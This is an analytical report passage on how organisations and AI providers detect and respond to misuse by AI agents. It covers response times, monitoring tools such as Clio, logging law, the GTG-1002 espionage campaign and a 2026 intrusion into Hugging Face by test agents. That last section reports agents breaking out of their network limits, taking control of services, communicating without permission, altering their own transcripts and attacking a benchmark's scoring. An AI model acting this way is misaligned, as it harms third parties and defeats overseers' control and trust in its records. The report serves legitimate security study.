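Suppose a hijacked agent copies 20 customer records a second. If detection takes five minutes and response another ten, a total of 900 seconds, the agent copies 18,000 records. If the organisation cuts detection to ten seconds but still needs ten minutes to respond, the agent copies 12,200. Cutting both to ten seconds reduces the total to 400. A faster detector is therefore of limited use if nobody acts on its alarms quickly.

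The formula does not work well when one action, such as a command to delete a database, causes most of the damage. In that case the organisation has to check the action before it takes effect, or at least keep backups that the agent cannot reach.

Revoking the agent's credential may not stop it if the service checked the credential only when the session began. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end the session. They may also have to cancel scheduled jobs and stop any subagents, which could have their own credentials.

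In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, the most common way to contain an agent was to disable its identity or revoke its tokens, at 49%, while 42% shut down the computing environment in which it ran. Shutting down the environment stops the program but may destroy evidence, so the organisation should already have copied the logs elsewhere.

Automatic responses save time, but they can interrupt legitimate work after a false alarm. The six agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Pathak and Jain's system has five levels of response, from allowing the action to quarantining the agent. Quarantine cancels the agent's tokens, removes it from the messaging system and blocks its network connections, which should also cut off an open session. When Pathak and Jain replaced the five levels with a choice between allowing and refusing, wrongful interventions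 rose from 1.1% to 8.9% of legitimate operations, because the system refused borderline cases that it would otherwise have flagged or redirected.

The system also needs a rule for what to do when it cannot verify a record. In a test with forged records, refusing high-risk operations that lacked a verified record let 1.3% of the forgeries through but reduced the system's availability by 8.2%. Allowing unverified operations avoided that loss of availability but let 18.4% through. Refusing is probably better for supplier payments, while an agent that schedules meetings could reasonably keep working.

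### Surveys of detection and response times

Delinea, which sells access-control software, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries. All worked at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 staff. Of the leaders, 87% said an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year (Delinea, 2026). Fewer than one in five organisations detected the latest case as it happened, and 55% took a day or longer.

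An agent copying 20 records a second could copy about 1.7 million if a day passed before anyone began to respond. Many cases are surely less serious, since an agent that opens one unnecessary folder also counts as exceeding its scope.

Help Net Security reports that 42% of the leaders surveyed had no automatic way to remove an AI system's access when a session ended. Only 36% of IT respondents could always trace an AI system's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. Without that information, it is harder to tell whether the access was misuse.

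Other vendors report similar delays. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) found that 32% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual steps. About 4% first learned of a problem from a customer or outside partner. For identity attacks in general, SANS Institute (2026) reported that 68% of organisations detected them within 24 hours and 55% contained them in that time.

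These surveys, like the vendor surveys described earlier, give only rough figures. Delinea says 51% of respondents check AI access against policy in real time, but Cequence says only 34% evaluate an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action. Respondents also can't count violations that nobody detected. Still, the results all indicate that many organisations would respond too slowly to stop a fast agent.

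### A test of automatic enforcement

Pathak and Jain tested whether software can act on monitoring data fast enough to prevent violations. Five agents handled European customers' personal data in a simulated shop, and one agent's settings sent data to the wrong region. Each of the ten runs had 500 operations, including 25 planted violations of four kinds: missing consent, biased decisions, data in the wrong region and unauthorised access.

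They compared the full system with four alternatives and counted a violation as prevented only if the block came before the operation finished.

| Method | Violations prevented |
|---|---|
| Logs and a dashboard | 27.1% |
| A general authorisation tool | 76.8% |
| Separate checks on each agent | 78.8% |
| A central gateway | 89.4% |
| The full system | 98.3% |

The dashboard result supports the argument that watching is not enough, but the number is hard to interpret. The dashboard took 15.2 seconds to reveal a violation and had no automatic enforcement, and the preprint does not explain how it prevented any violations. The preprint also measures the full system's typical delay of 127 milliseconds from the end of a recorded step, yet it counts blocks that happened before the operation finished. Both can be true if an operation continues after the recorded step, but the preprint does not say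 whether it does.

The comparison may also favour the new system because Pathak and Jain left the rival tools mostly at their default settings and did not give them the data that traces information from agent to agent. They acknowledge that experts might get better results from those tools, but argue that checks on individual agents would still miss violations like the three-agent transfer to the United States. That seems right, but the size of the new system's advantage remains uncertain.

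In a second test on 12,000 records of more realistic activity, Pathak and Jain report that the system prevented 99.7% of violations. They count about 37 failures, which is 0.3% of all 12,000 records. If only some of those records contained violations, the failure rate among violations must have been higher. With 600 violations, for example, it would be about 6%.

The planted violations made up 5% of operations, far more than the 10 in a million of the earlier example. At 5%, wrongly intervening in 0.9% of legitimate operations produces about four false interventions for every 25 violations. With a million actions a day and 10 cases of misuse, the same rate would produce about 9,000 false interventions a day. The preprint gives a lower rate of 0.14% in another test with the same share of violations, but that would still produce about 1,400 a day. An organisation would therefore need to measure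 the false-alarm rate on its own traffic before letting such a system block actions.

Pathak and Jain also acknowledge that they used only five agents, one agent framework and known types of violation, and did not test an adversary who adapts to the monitoring. The experiment shows that automatic enforcement can work quickly in a small system, but it provides little evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed against a large one.

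### Cost, fragmented logs and privacy

Agents' long, repetitive logs are expensive to store and search. He and Yu give typical cloud prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per gigabyte of logs collected and $0.005 per gigabyte searched. An organisation that produces 10 terabytes of logs a day would pay $1,000 to $5,000 a day for collection and $50 for each search of one day's logs. Detectors that search the same data every few minutes can multiply the bill.

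He and Yu cite studies finding that 80% to 90% of log data is unchanging material, such as field names and repeated addresses. Their protocol records mainly what has changed, and in tests on cloud services it produced 96.4% less data than a common format. The same reduction would shrink 10 terabytes of logs to 0.36. Savings may be smaller for agents' conversations, which contain more varied text than the ordinary software logs used in the tests.

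A cheaper policy is to keep a short record of every action and the full content only for high-risk or flagged ones. Dempsey and colleagues advise organisations to consider dropping data that they do not need for reports and that does not improve security. Organisations should do this carefully, because after an intrusion investigators may need records that never triggered an alarm. They can instead move old records to slow, inexpensive storage.

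Staff can cost more than storage. Participants in NIST's workshops said human reviewers were expensive and qualified people were hard to hire. Some said organisations might avoid monitoring unless it became cheaper. Based on the false-alarm calculation, organisations could economise first by preventing false alarms with better detectors or narrower permissions, since each one prevented saves an analyst's time.

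Fragmented logging is harder to solve with money alone. An agent's actions may leave records with several cloud providers, in different formats and with clocks that disagree. Rao and colleagues note that communication delays also make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. A common log format, synchronised clocks and task identifiers make it easier to reconstruct events. The six agencies also recommend one audit log for all communication between agents. If a tool comes from an outside supplier, the organisation may need a contract that guarantees access to its logs. The organisation should also find out how quickly those logs arrive, because logs received the next morning are useful for an investigation but too late for stopping an overnight attack.

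Detailed monitoring can expose private information about employees and customers. The invoice agent's logs include suppliers' bank details, and an agent that answers personnel questions may record someone's illness. Recording less detail protects privacy but makes misuse harder to recognise. Rao and colleagues found this conflict in both their workshops and the research literature. Some tools publish only aggregated patterns of use, which can show, for example, that agents are handling more medical questions, but not which account stole a patient's file.

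An organisation can let software scan the full records while analysts read only the parts connected to an alarm. It can also delete content after a fixed period and log every search analysts make. These measures reduce casual snooping, but with a high false-alarm rate, analysts will still read many innocent people's records. At 1,000 false alarms a day, narrowing the search to high-risk calls would protect privacy as well as save time.

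### Learning from alarms and misses

After an investigation, the organisation can correct the rule that failed, remove a permission the agent didn't need, or add a missing field to the log. Dempsey and colleagues also recommend changing how often checks run. For example, weekly inventory checks could become fortnightly or monthly if they find little change for six months, and fortnightly log reviews should become weekly if they find more and more anomalies. For agents that act every second, these adjustments need to happen on a much shorter timescale.

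By investigating alarms, an organisation learns about false alarms but not about misuse that raised no alarm. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions could in principle reveal what the detectors missed, but it rarely will when misuse is rare. If there were 10 cases of misuse in a million actions, a sample of 1,000 would contain an average of 0.01 cases even if the detectors had caught none of them, so reviewing 1,000 actions every day would find about one case every 100 days.

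Planted tests are more efficient. Without telling the analysts, a security team can send the invoice agent a fake invoice payable to an account the company controls, then time each stage from the payment to the end of the agent's session. If the team plants 20 such invoices and the detectors catch 19, the measured detection rate is 95%, although with so few tests the true rate could be as low as about 75%. The result applies only to the kinds of fraud the team thought to imitate.

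## What can be detected, and who is placed to see it

A test with fake invoices measures only how well an organisation detects fake invoices. Other kinds of misuse leave traces in other records, which the organisation may not have access to. The table lists eight kinds of misuse, the record most likely to reveal each, and who usually holds it.

| Misuse | Record that would show it | Who holds the record | Main blind spot |
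|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside the agent's scope | The database's or service's access log, compared with the agent's inventory entry | Deployer or outside service | Access that the credentials allow but the task does not need |
| Unusual data transfer | Network, gateway and mail logs | Deployer | Small transfers through a service the agent normally uses |
| Changed privileges | The identity service's log | Deployer | A change made through a genuine administrator's stolen account |
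| Deleted logs | A copy kept elsewhere, missing sequence numbers, missing heartbeats | Whoever keeps the copy | Events that no logger recorded |
| Runaway computing | Usage meters and bills | Cloud company or model provider | A large legitimate job looks the same |
| Requests for harmful content | Prompts and outputs | Provider | Requests divided among several accounts or providers |
| Fraud through permitted actions | The ledger, compared with purchase orders and the supplier's own records | Deployer, bank and supplier | A false invoice that a person genuinely approved |
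| Subtly wrong work | The work itself, checked against its sources | Deployer or customer | Nobody knows the right answer until much later |

Software can often detect changed privileges or deleted logs, because the organisation can write rules to flag them in advance. Runaway computing, such as an agent stuck in a loop or a thief running jobs on a stolen key, at least appears on the account holder's bill.

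Subtly wrong work is much harder to detect because the agent may have done nothing unusual. Suppose an agent summarises 200 contracts and leaves a cancellation fee out of four of them. A reviewer who checks ten summaries at random has about a 19% chance of picking any of the four. To notice the omission, the reviewer also has to read the contracts, since a summary with a missing fee looks complete. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that the correct answers needed to judge a deployed system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable.

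### The same log from a test and an attack

Fraud through permitted actions is hard to detect for another reason. The records show what happened, but whether it was misuse depends on why. Suppose a company finds these entries in its logs one morning:

- 02:10, an outside machine checks 40 of the company's servers for weaknesses
- 02:35, it logs in to one server with an old password
- 02:50, it copies 20 customer records
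- 03:05, it disconnects

This could be a break-in or a penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. Testers may copy a few records to prove that a weakness is real. A break-in and a test could therefore produce the same four entries, and could involve the same AI agent running the same software.

An investigator can detect the act by establishing that someone logged in and copied the records, but detecting the purpose requires establishing who they did it for and why. As with the unlogged email in Zhao and colleagues' argument, the investigator cannot tell from the logs alone whether it was a test or an attack.

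To tell an authorized security test from an attack, the company needs facts from outside the logs. A work order for a test would name the servers to be tested, the dates and the machines that the testers will use. If the testers target 40 servers but the order covers only 30, they have exceeded their authority on the other ten. But anyone can write a work order, so a provider or cloud company that receives one should confirm it with the target, using contact details it found independently.

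The account's history also helps. A security firm that has run similar tests for two years is a more plausible tester than someone who opened an account yesterday. But an attacker can take over an account with a good history. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole keys for AI services from companies they had broken into, then used one of them, probably from an account with a good history, to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

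The target's consent is the strongest evidence, because consent makes the test legitimate, but even this evidence has limits. Many companies run bug-bounty programmes, which invite outsiders to look for flaws and pay for what they find. According to Anthropic, one attacker claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. An investigator who knew only about the bounties might have taken the attacker for a legitimate researcher.

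The same difficulty occurs inside a company. Jon Baker of the security vendor AttackIQ says in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* that an outside attacker may behave much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He recommends checking whether the action makes sense for the agent's role and what happened before and after it. Later events can distinguish a tester, who delivers a list of weaknesses, from an extortionist, who demands money, but by then the extortionist already has the data.

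A deployer can often respond before it knows the purpose of an activity. If the company notices the login at 02:35, it can block the machine and then phone the testing firm. A mistake would delay the testers by a few hours. The choice is harder for a provider, whose customers include many people with good reasons to test their own servers. Refusing them all would leave those servers less secure.

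### What each observer can see

The provider has the prompts, the outputs and the tool results that the customer's software sends back to the model. It can also compare accounts, so only the provider can notice when 50 accounts send almost the same unusual request. But the provider sees few effects directly. A tool result that reads "login succeeded" comes from the customer's software, and the provider cannot check it against the target's server. Some business customers also have contracts under which the provider retains nothing, so it may not even have the conversation.

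The deployer can see effects in its own systems, such as a bank transfer, a changed file or a new permission. It also has the purchase orders and contracts that help explain them. It does not see other customers' conversations, so it cannot tell whether a suspicious invoice it received also went to 200 other companies. If the deployer is the attacker, then the attacker controls the deployer's records.

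An affected third party sees only what reaches it, such as a login attempt, a fraudulent email or a payment that is too small. It usually can't tell whether an AI agent was involved, and it has no access to the prompts. Sometimes it sees nothing. In one espionage campaign described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, attackers took over people's messaging accounts and hid the usual sign that someone had read their messages.

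Rao and colleagues cite a finding that developers, hosting companies and providers each have only part of the information they need. A developer may not know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and passes on what it learns.

### GTG-1002

One case shows how much a provider can learn from its own records. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes that the Chinese state sponsored it.

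The attackers hid their purpose from Claude. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be carrying out defensive tests, and their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack but does not name the signal involved. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

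At the peak, Anthropic could see thousands of requests, often several a second, which is too fast for a person. Far more data went into the model than text came out, and Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen data instead of writing explanations for someone to read. The timing of the requests also showed when the group worked. According to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

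From such patterns, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That estimate covers only the running of the attacks, not the whole project. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and that people built it.

The company acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude. It could not directly see other tools or what the attackers did with stolen data afterwards. It "validated a handful of successful intrusions" but does not explain how.

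Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, as an honest deployer would. An investigator reading the same conversations also has to check them, for example by looking in the target's login records to see whether a stolen password worked.

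### Criticism of the evidence

Security specialists complained that the report gave them little to act on. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses or file hashes that other organisations can search for in their own logs. He added that the techniques were standard and that existing tools could already detect them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* also complained about the missing indicators.

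Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That would help those organisations, but a company without such an agreement could not check whether it had been a target unless Anthropic contacted it.

Other critics questioned how much the public evidence proved. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained in its report how it attributed the campaign to China, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution at the time. Klein later described some of the evidence to CyberScoop, including overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier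 Chinese groups, but said he could not disclose all of it.

The account could still be accurate, but readers have to trust the company that holds the logs, and that company made at least one large mistake. Anthropic's shorter summary, published under the same title, originally gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several a second. Outsiders might have doubted the first figure, but they had no records to check it against.

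The company's September 2026 report gives more detail about some cases, including the names of malicious programs and operators' aliases. For the espionage campaign mentioned above, it also cites a July 2026 report in which Microsoft's security researchers described the same method of theft. Agreement between two companies with different records is better evidence than a longer report from either one, provided neither relied on the other's findings.

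### Sharing information about incidents

By combining their records, observers can answer questions that none of them could answer alone. Suppose the provider gives the company in the earlier example the times and network addresses of suspicious requests. The company can search its logs, find the 02:35 login and confirm that the password worked. It can also tell the provider whether it had ordered a test. The provider can then decide whether to ban the account and warn the other targets.

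In practice, such exchanges depend mostly on private agreements and personal contacts. Rao and colleagues cite research that identifies the lack of a central reporting body as a gap. Several public databases record AI incidents, but each has its own criteria for inclusion. Participants in NIST's workshops did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability. They also said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so an unpublicized fraud against a small firm may never enter any database.

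Organisations may keep incidents to themselves because disclosure can bring lawsuits or embarrassment, and because the law may forbid them to share activity logs that contain personal data without consent. A company can avoid part of the legal problem by sharing times, addresses and file hashes without the conversations. However, some of those details can still identify a person, and the recipient will know less about the attacker's aim.

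### Finding patterns across accounts with Clio

The provider's main advantage is that it can compare accounts, but reading millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns without having people read every conversation. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

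1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description, such as what the user asked for, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. The tool discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another check removes summaries that contain private information.
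5. Analysts browse the remaining groups, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

The grouping method in step 2 is called k-means. The software chooses k centre points, assigns each description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. It is trying to minimise

sum of |x_i - m_i|²

where x_i is the list of numbers for description i and m_i is the centre of its group. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the known mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

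Grouping similar conversations can reveal misuse that can't be seen in any one of them. Anthropic's Clio tool found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was running them as a coordinated network to produce spam, and banned them. Clio also led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude without permission.

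Staff could ban those accounts because Clio has a different mode for safety work. This mode skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets authorised staff trace the results back to individual accounts. Designated reviewers may then read flagged conversations. Privacy protections are therefore deliberately weaker when Anthropic looks for misuse than when it studies general usage.

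Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot determine a user's intentions. It analyses conversations, so it has no record of what people do with the answers. It is also poorly suited to rare events. If one person in a group of 400 asks for help with something terrible, a summary based on a sample of the group may not mention it. Clio also cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic treats Clio's results as leads and does not automatically ban accounts based on them.

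Clio's privacy protections have limits too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations. An outsider who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add their own conversations, could make the published summaries reveal that person's illness in up to 65% of cases. The attack worked on fewer people when Clio analysed more conversations. Because the patients were invented, the experiment shows only that such a leak is possible.

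Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned whether an attacker could realistically do this. It is exploring better filtering and access restrictions. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these measures will be enough without a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

The question became more pressing when Anthropic let outsiders use the tool. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data and could not reidentify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker who learns about a study from the researchers and plants conversations in it.

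The pilot also showed that the results depend on how researchers word their questions to the model. A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and Anthropic found these errors hard to catch because privacy protections prevent anyone from reading the underlying conversations. Outside researchers can therefore learn roughly what people use Claude for, but they can't use such data to verify an account of a particular attack.

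### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Four articles of the EU AI Act require companies to keep records they might otherwise discard. The articles apply to high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its life |
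| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report risks and serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use |

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments in force since 27 July had postponed the high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, a company may keep such logs because it finds them useful or another law requires them.

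Article 12 is fairly general about what logs must contain. They must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works. The Act is more precise about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

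The logs of a system that ranks job applicants might record that it gave an applicant a score of 38 at 14:02 on 3 March, and which version of the model it used. With enough entries, an investigator could find that scores for older applicants fell after an update. The logs probably wouldn't show whether a recruiter had chosen the settings to exclude older people, and the recruiter's emails might be better evidence of that purpose. If an applicant complained nine months later, the company might have lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

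These duties would not cover many of the examples in this section. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, and neither is a general programming agent. Even if the duties applied to the tools that GTG-1002 used, the deployer was GTG-1002 itself, and an espionage group is unlikely to keep logs for a regulator. The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which is more relevant to a case like GTG-1002.

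### Misuse that no provider can watch

Anthropic's evidence all came from people who used its service. When someone runs an openly released model on private hardware, no provider has a copy of the conversation. A participant in NIST's workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A developer that discovers misuse can stop distributing the model, but people who have already copied it can keep using it.

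A company that hosts open models for customers is better placed to detect misuse. It has customer accounts and can have access to prompts, so it can monitor its service much as Anthropic does. Attackers can avoid this monitoring by running models on private hardware. If they rent the hardware, the cloud company may notice heavy use, but it can't tell from billing records whether a customer is writing malware or training a weather model.

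The effect on provider monitoring is hard to estimate. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that count covers only what one company found on its own service, so it can't be used to estimate misuse elsewhere. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she found it odd that a Chinese state group used Claude when the group could have built something private. She suspected the group wanted to be seen, but offered no direct evidence.

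Capable attackers have nevertheless continued to use monitored services. The campaigns in Anthropic's September 2026 report include suspected state espionage, almost a year after the company exposed GTG-1002. Attackers may stay because these services are more convenient or offer better models, but either advantage could shrink as open models improve.

When attackers use private models, detection depends on the people and organisations they affect. The company in the earlier example can still detect the 02:35 login, because its server records it whichever model the attacker used. Misuse that affects nobody else's systems is harder to find. If someone privately generates a thousand fake product reviews, no outside record exists until they post the first one, and then the website may have only the text, the account and the time of posting.

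## Two intrusions by AI agents in 2026 and what the records showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

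The agents were not deployed to customers, and they ran without several safeguards that OpenAI puts around its products, including filters for dangerous requests and a second model that reviews risky tool calls. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent. The intrusion is therefore poor evidence of how often a deployed product would do something similar.

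The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence about monitoring because OpenAI's agents had tools, credentials and a restricted network, and the company had logs, alarms and staff on call, much as a deployer would. Hugging Face was an affected third party with production systems in public use, and the intrusion was an ordinary emergency for its staff.

### The evidence in order

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

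| Date | Evidence | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices that an agent has reached the internet without permission | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the internal network | OpenAI |
| 5 July | After an internal service fails, responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First of the actions that Hugging Face later recovered | A third party's machine |
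| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server returns secret data to an agent | Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action | Hugging Face and the third party's machine |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown AI agent system | Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | Both companies |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alarm reports unusual activity by accounts on OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI |
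| 20 July | The two companies compare findings and see that they match | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Public |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline | Public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | Public |

OpenAI had useful evidence two weeks before the intrusion. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders took the compromised service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the open internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

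In both cases, the records existed and people read them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate how significant it was that the agents were communicating with each other. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the intrusion, because later runs carried it out. Suspending all such tests until someone had explained the agents' behaviour would probably have prevented it.

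### Who noticed what first

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. Its notice, published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which implies Monday 13 July at the earliest. That is at least 43 hours after secret data was first extracted from a production server, and most of those hours fell on a weekend.

Hugging Face says that AI-assisted analysis of its telemetry detected the intrusion. *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a TechTrenches newsletter article, adds that the software linked the warning signs but failed to alert the on-call team. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the agents' early probing had produced a series of weak signals, each below the threshold for escalation. The software may therefore have detected the intrusion some time before anyone knew about it.

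Accounts of how OpenAI learned of the breach give different impressions. According to OpenAI's summary, the company detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, repeats that sequence, which could suggest that OpenAI discovered the breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI did not know about it until a week afterwards. The software developer Simon Willison, working from a talk by OpenAI staff, writes that the company learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

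The details in OpenAI's report support Forlini and Willison. The alarm on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI states that this activity did not contribute to the breach of Hugging Face. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

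OpenAI's alarms never directly detected the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI staff found it through a later incident and confirmed it by comparing records with Hugging Face. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the server name, which might have let it ask OpenAI sooner. As late as 20 July, coverage such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) did not name the agent's operator.

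The accounts also disagree on smaller points. Willison lists OpenAI's enquiry as a customer under 16 July, while OpenAI dates it to 17 July. TechTrenches dates containment to 16 July, three days after the last recovered action. That gap could be explained if the agents had mostly stopped before Hugging Face finished closing their access. Some support for this comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine. Activity may therefore have declined partly because the test runs ended, as well as because of Hugging Face's defences.

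### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

The agents had taken over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. During its response, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, investigators translated the logs into individual commands and test submissions, then matched them with records from Hugging Face's data-processing servers and other parts of its platform. This produced about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups.

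The commands, outputs and files on the Modal machine differ from a self-report because the agents needed them for their work and did not produce them to explain themselves to an overseer. An agent has to send a command to a distant server to run it there, even if the step is embarrassing and the agent later leaves it out of its closing summary.

The agents had full control of the machine and could have altered or deleted its logs, so the logs were still not an independent record and failed the tests described earlier. The logs became strong evidence when Hugging Face found matching entries on servers that had recorded the same events separately.

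The agents' logs also contained misleading material. SANS reports that the logs mixed events with the agents' monologues and with benchmark code that resembled malicious software. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity.

Hugging Face's investigators did much of this with AI. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an openly released model, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. Running the model on their own hardware also kept stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it.

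Another group of researchers found part of the evidence without help from either company. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, which appears to be sponsored content, describes how they retrieved 510 of 544 objects that agents had left in two public repositories. Their system's timestamps cover about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July, or 8% of the campaign. The earliest upload came 54 minutes after the time OpenAI gives for agents first running commands on a production server. The timestamps support the published sequence for one important evening, but not for the other four days.

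The total of 17,600 covers only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, so the real number was probably higher. Many also took place outside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts:

| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The first two days account for 4,914 actions, or 28% of the total. No data had yet been taken from a production server, so Hugging Face had little to detect. Another 11,569 actions, nearly two thirds of the total, occurred on 11 and 12 July, before the week in which the company says it detected the intrusion.

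### What the records leave uncertain

The reconstruction shows what the agents did more clearly than why they did it. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions to copy. METR's investigators were two of its own staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found instead that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked.

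Hugging Face's logs could not have shown which purpose the agents had, because an agent might take the same files for either one. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The reasoning is a self-report, but METR's account is more convincing than one agent's explanation would be, because many agents gave similar explanations and METR also had the messages they wrote to each other.

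The transcripts also needed checking, because METR found that agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. METR also delegated much of its analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, because nobody could read all the material in the time available.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they would study and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, so the times of its alarms and shutdowns come mainly from OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face can confirm when the two companies spoke. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff, run the models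 involved and search their training data.

### What a 30-minute alert would mean

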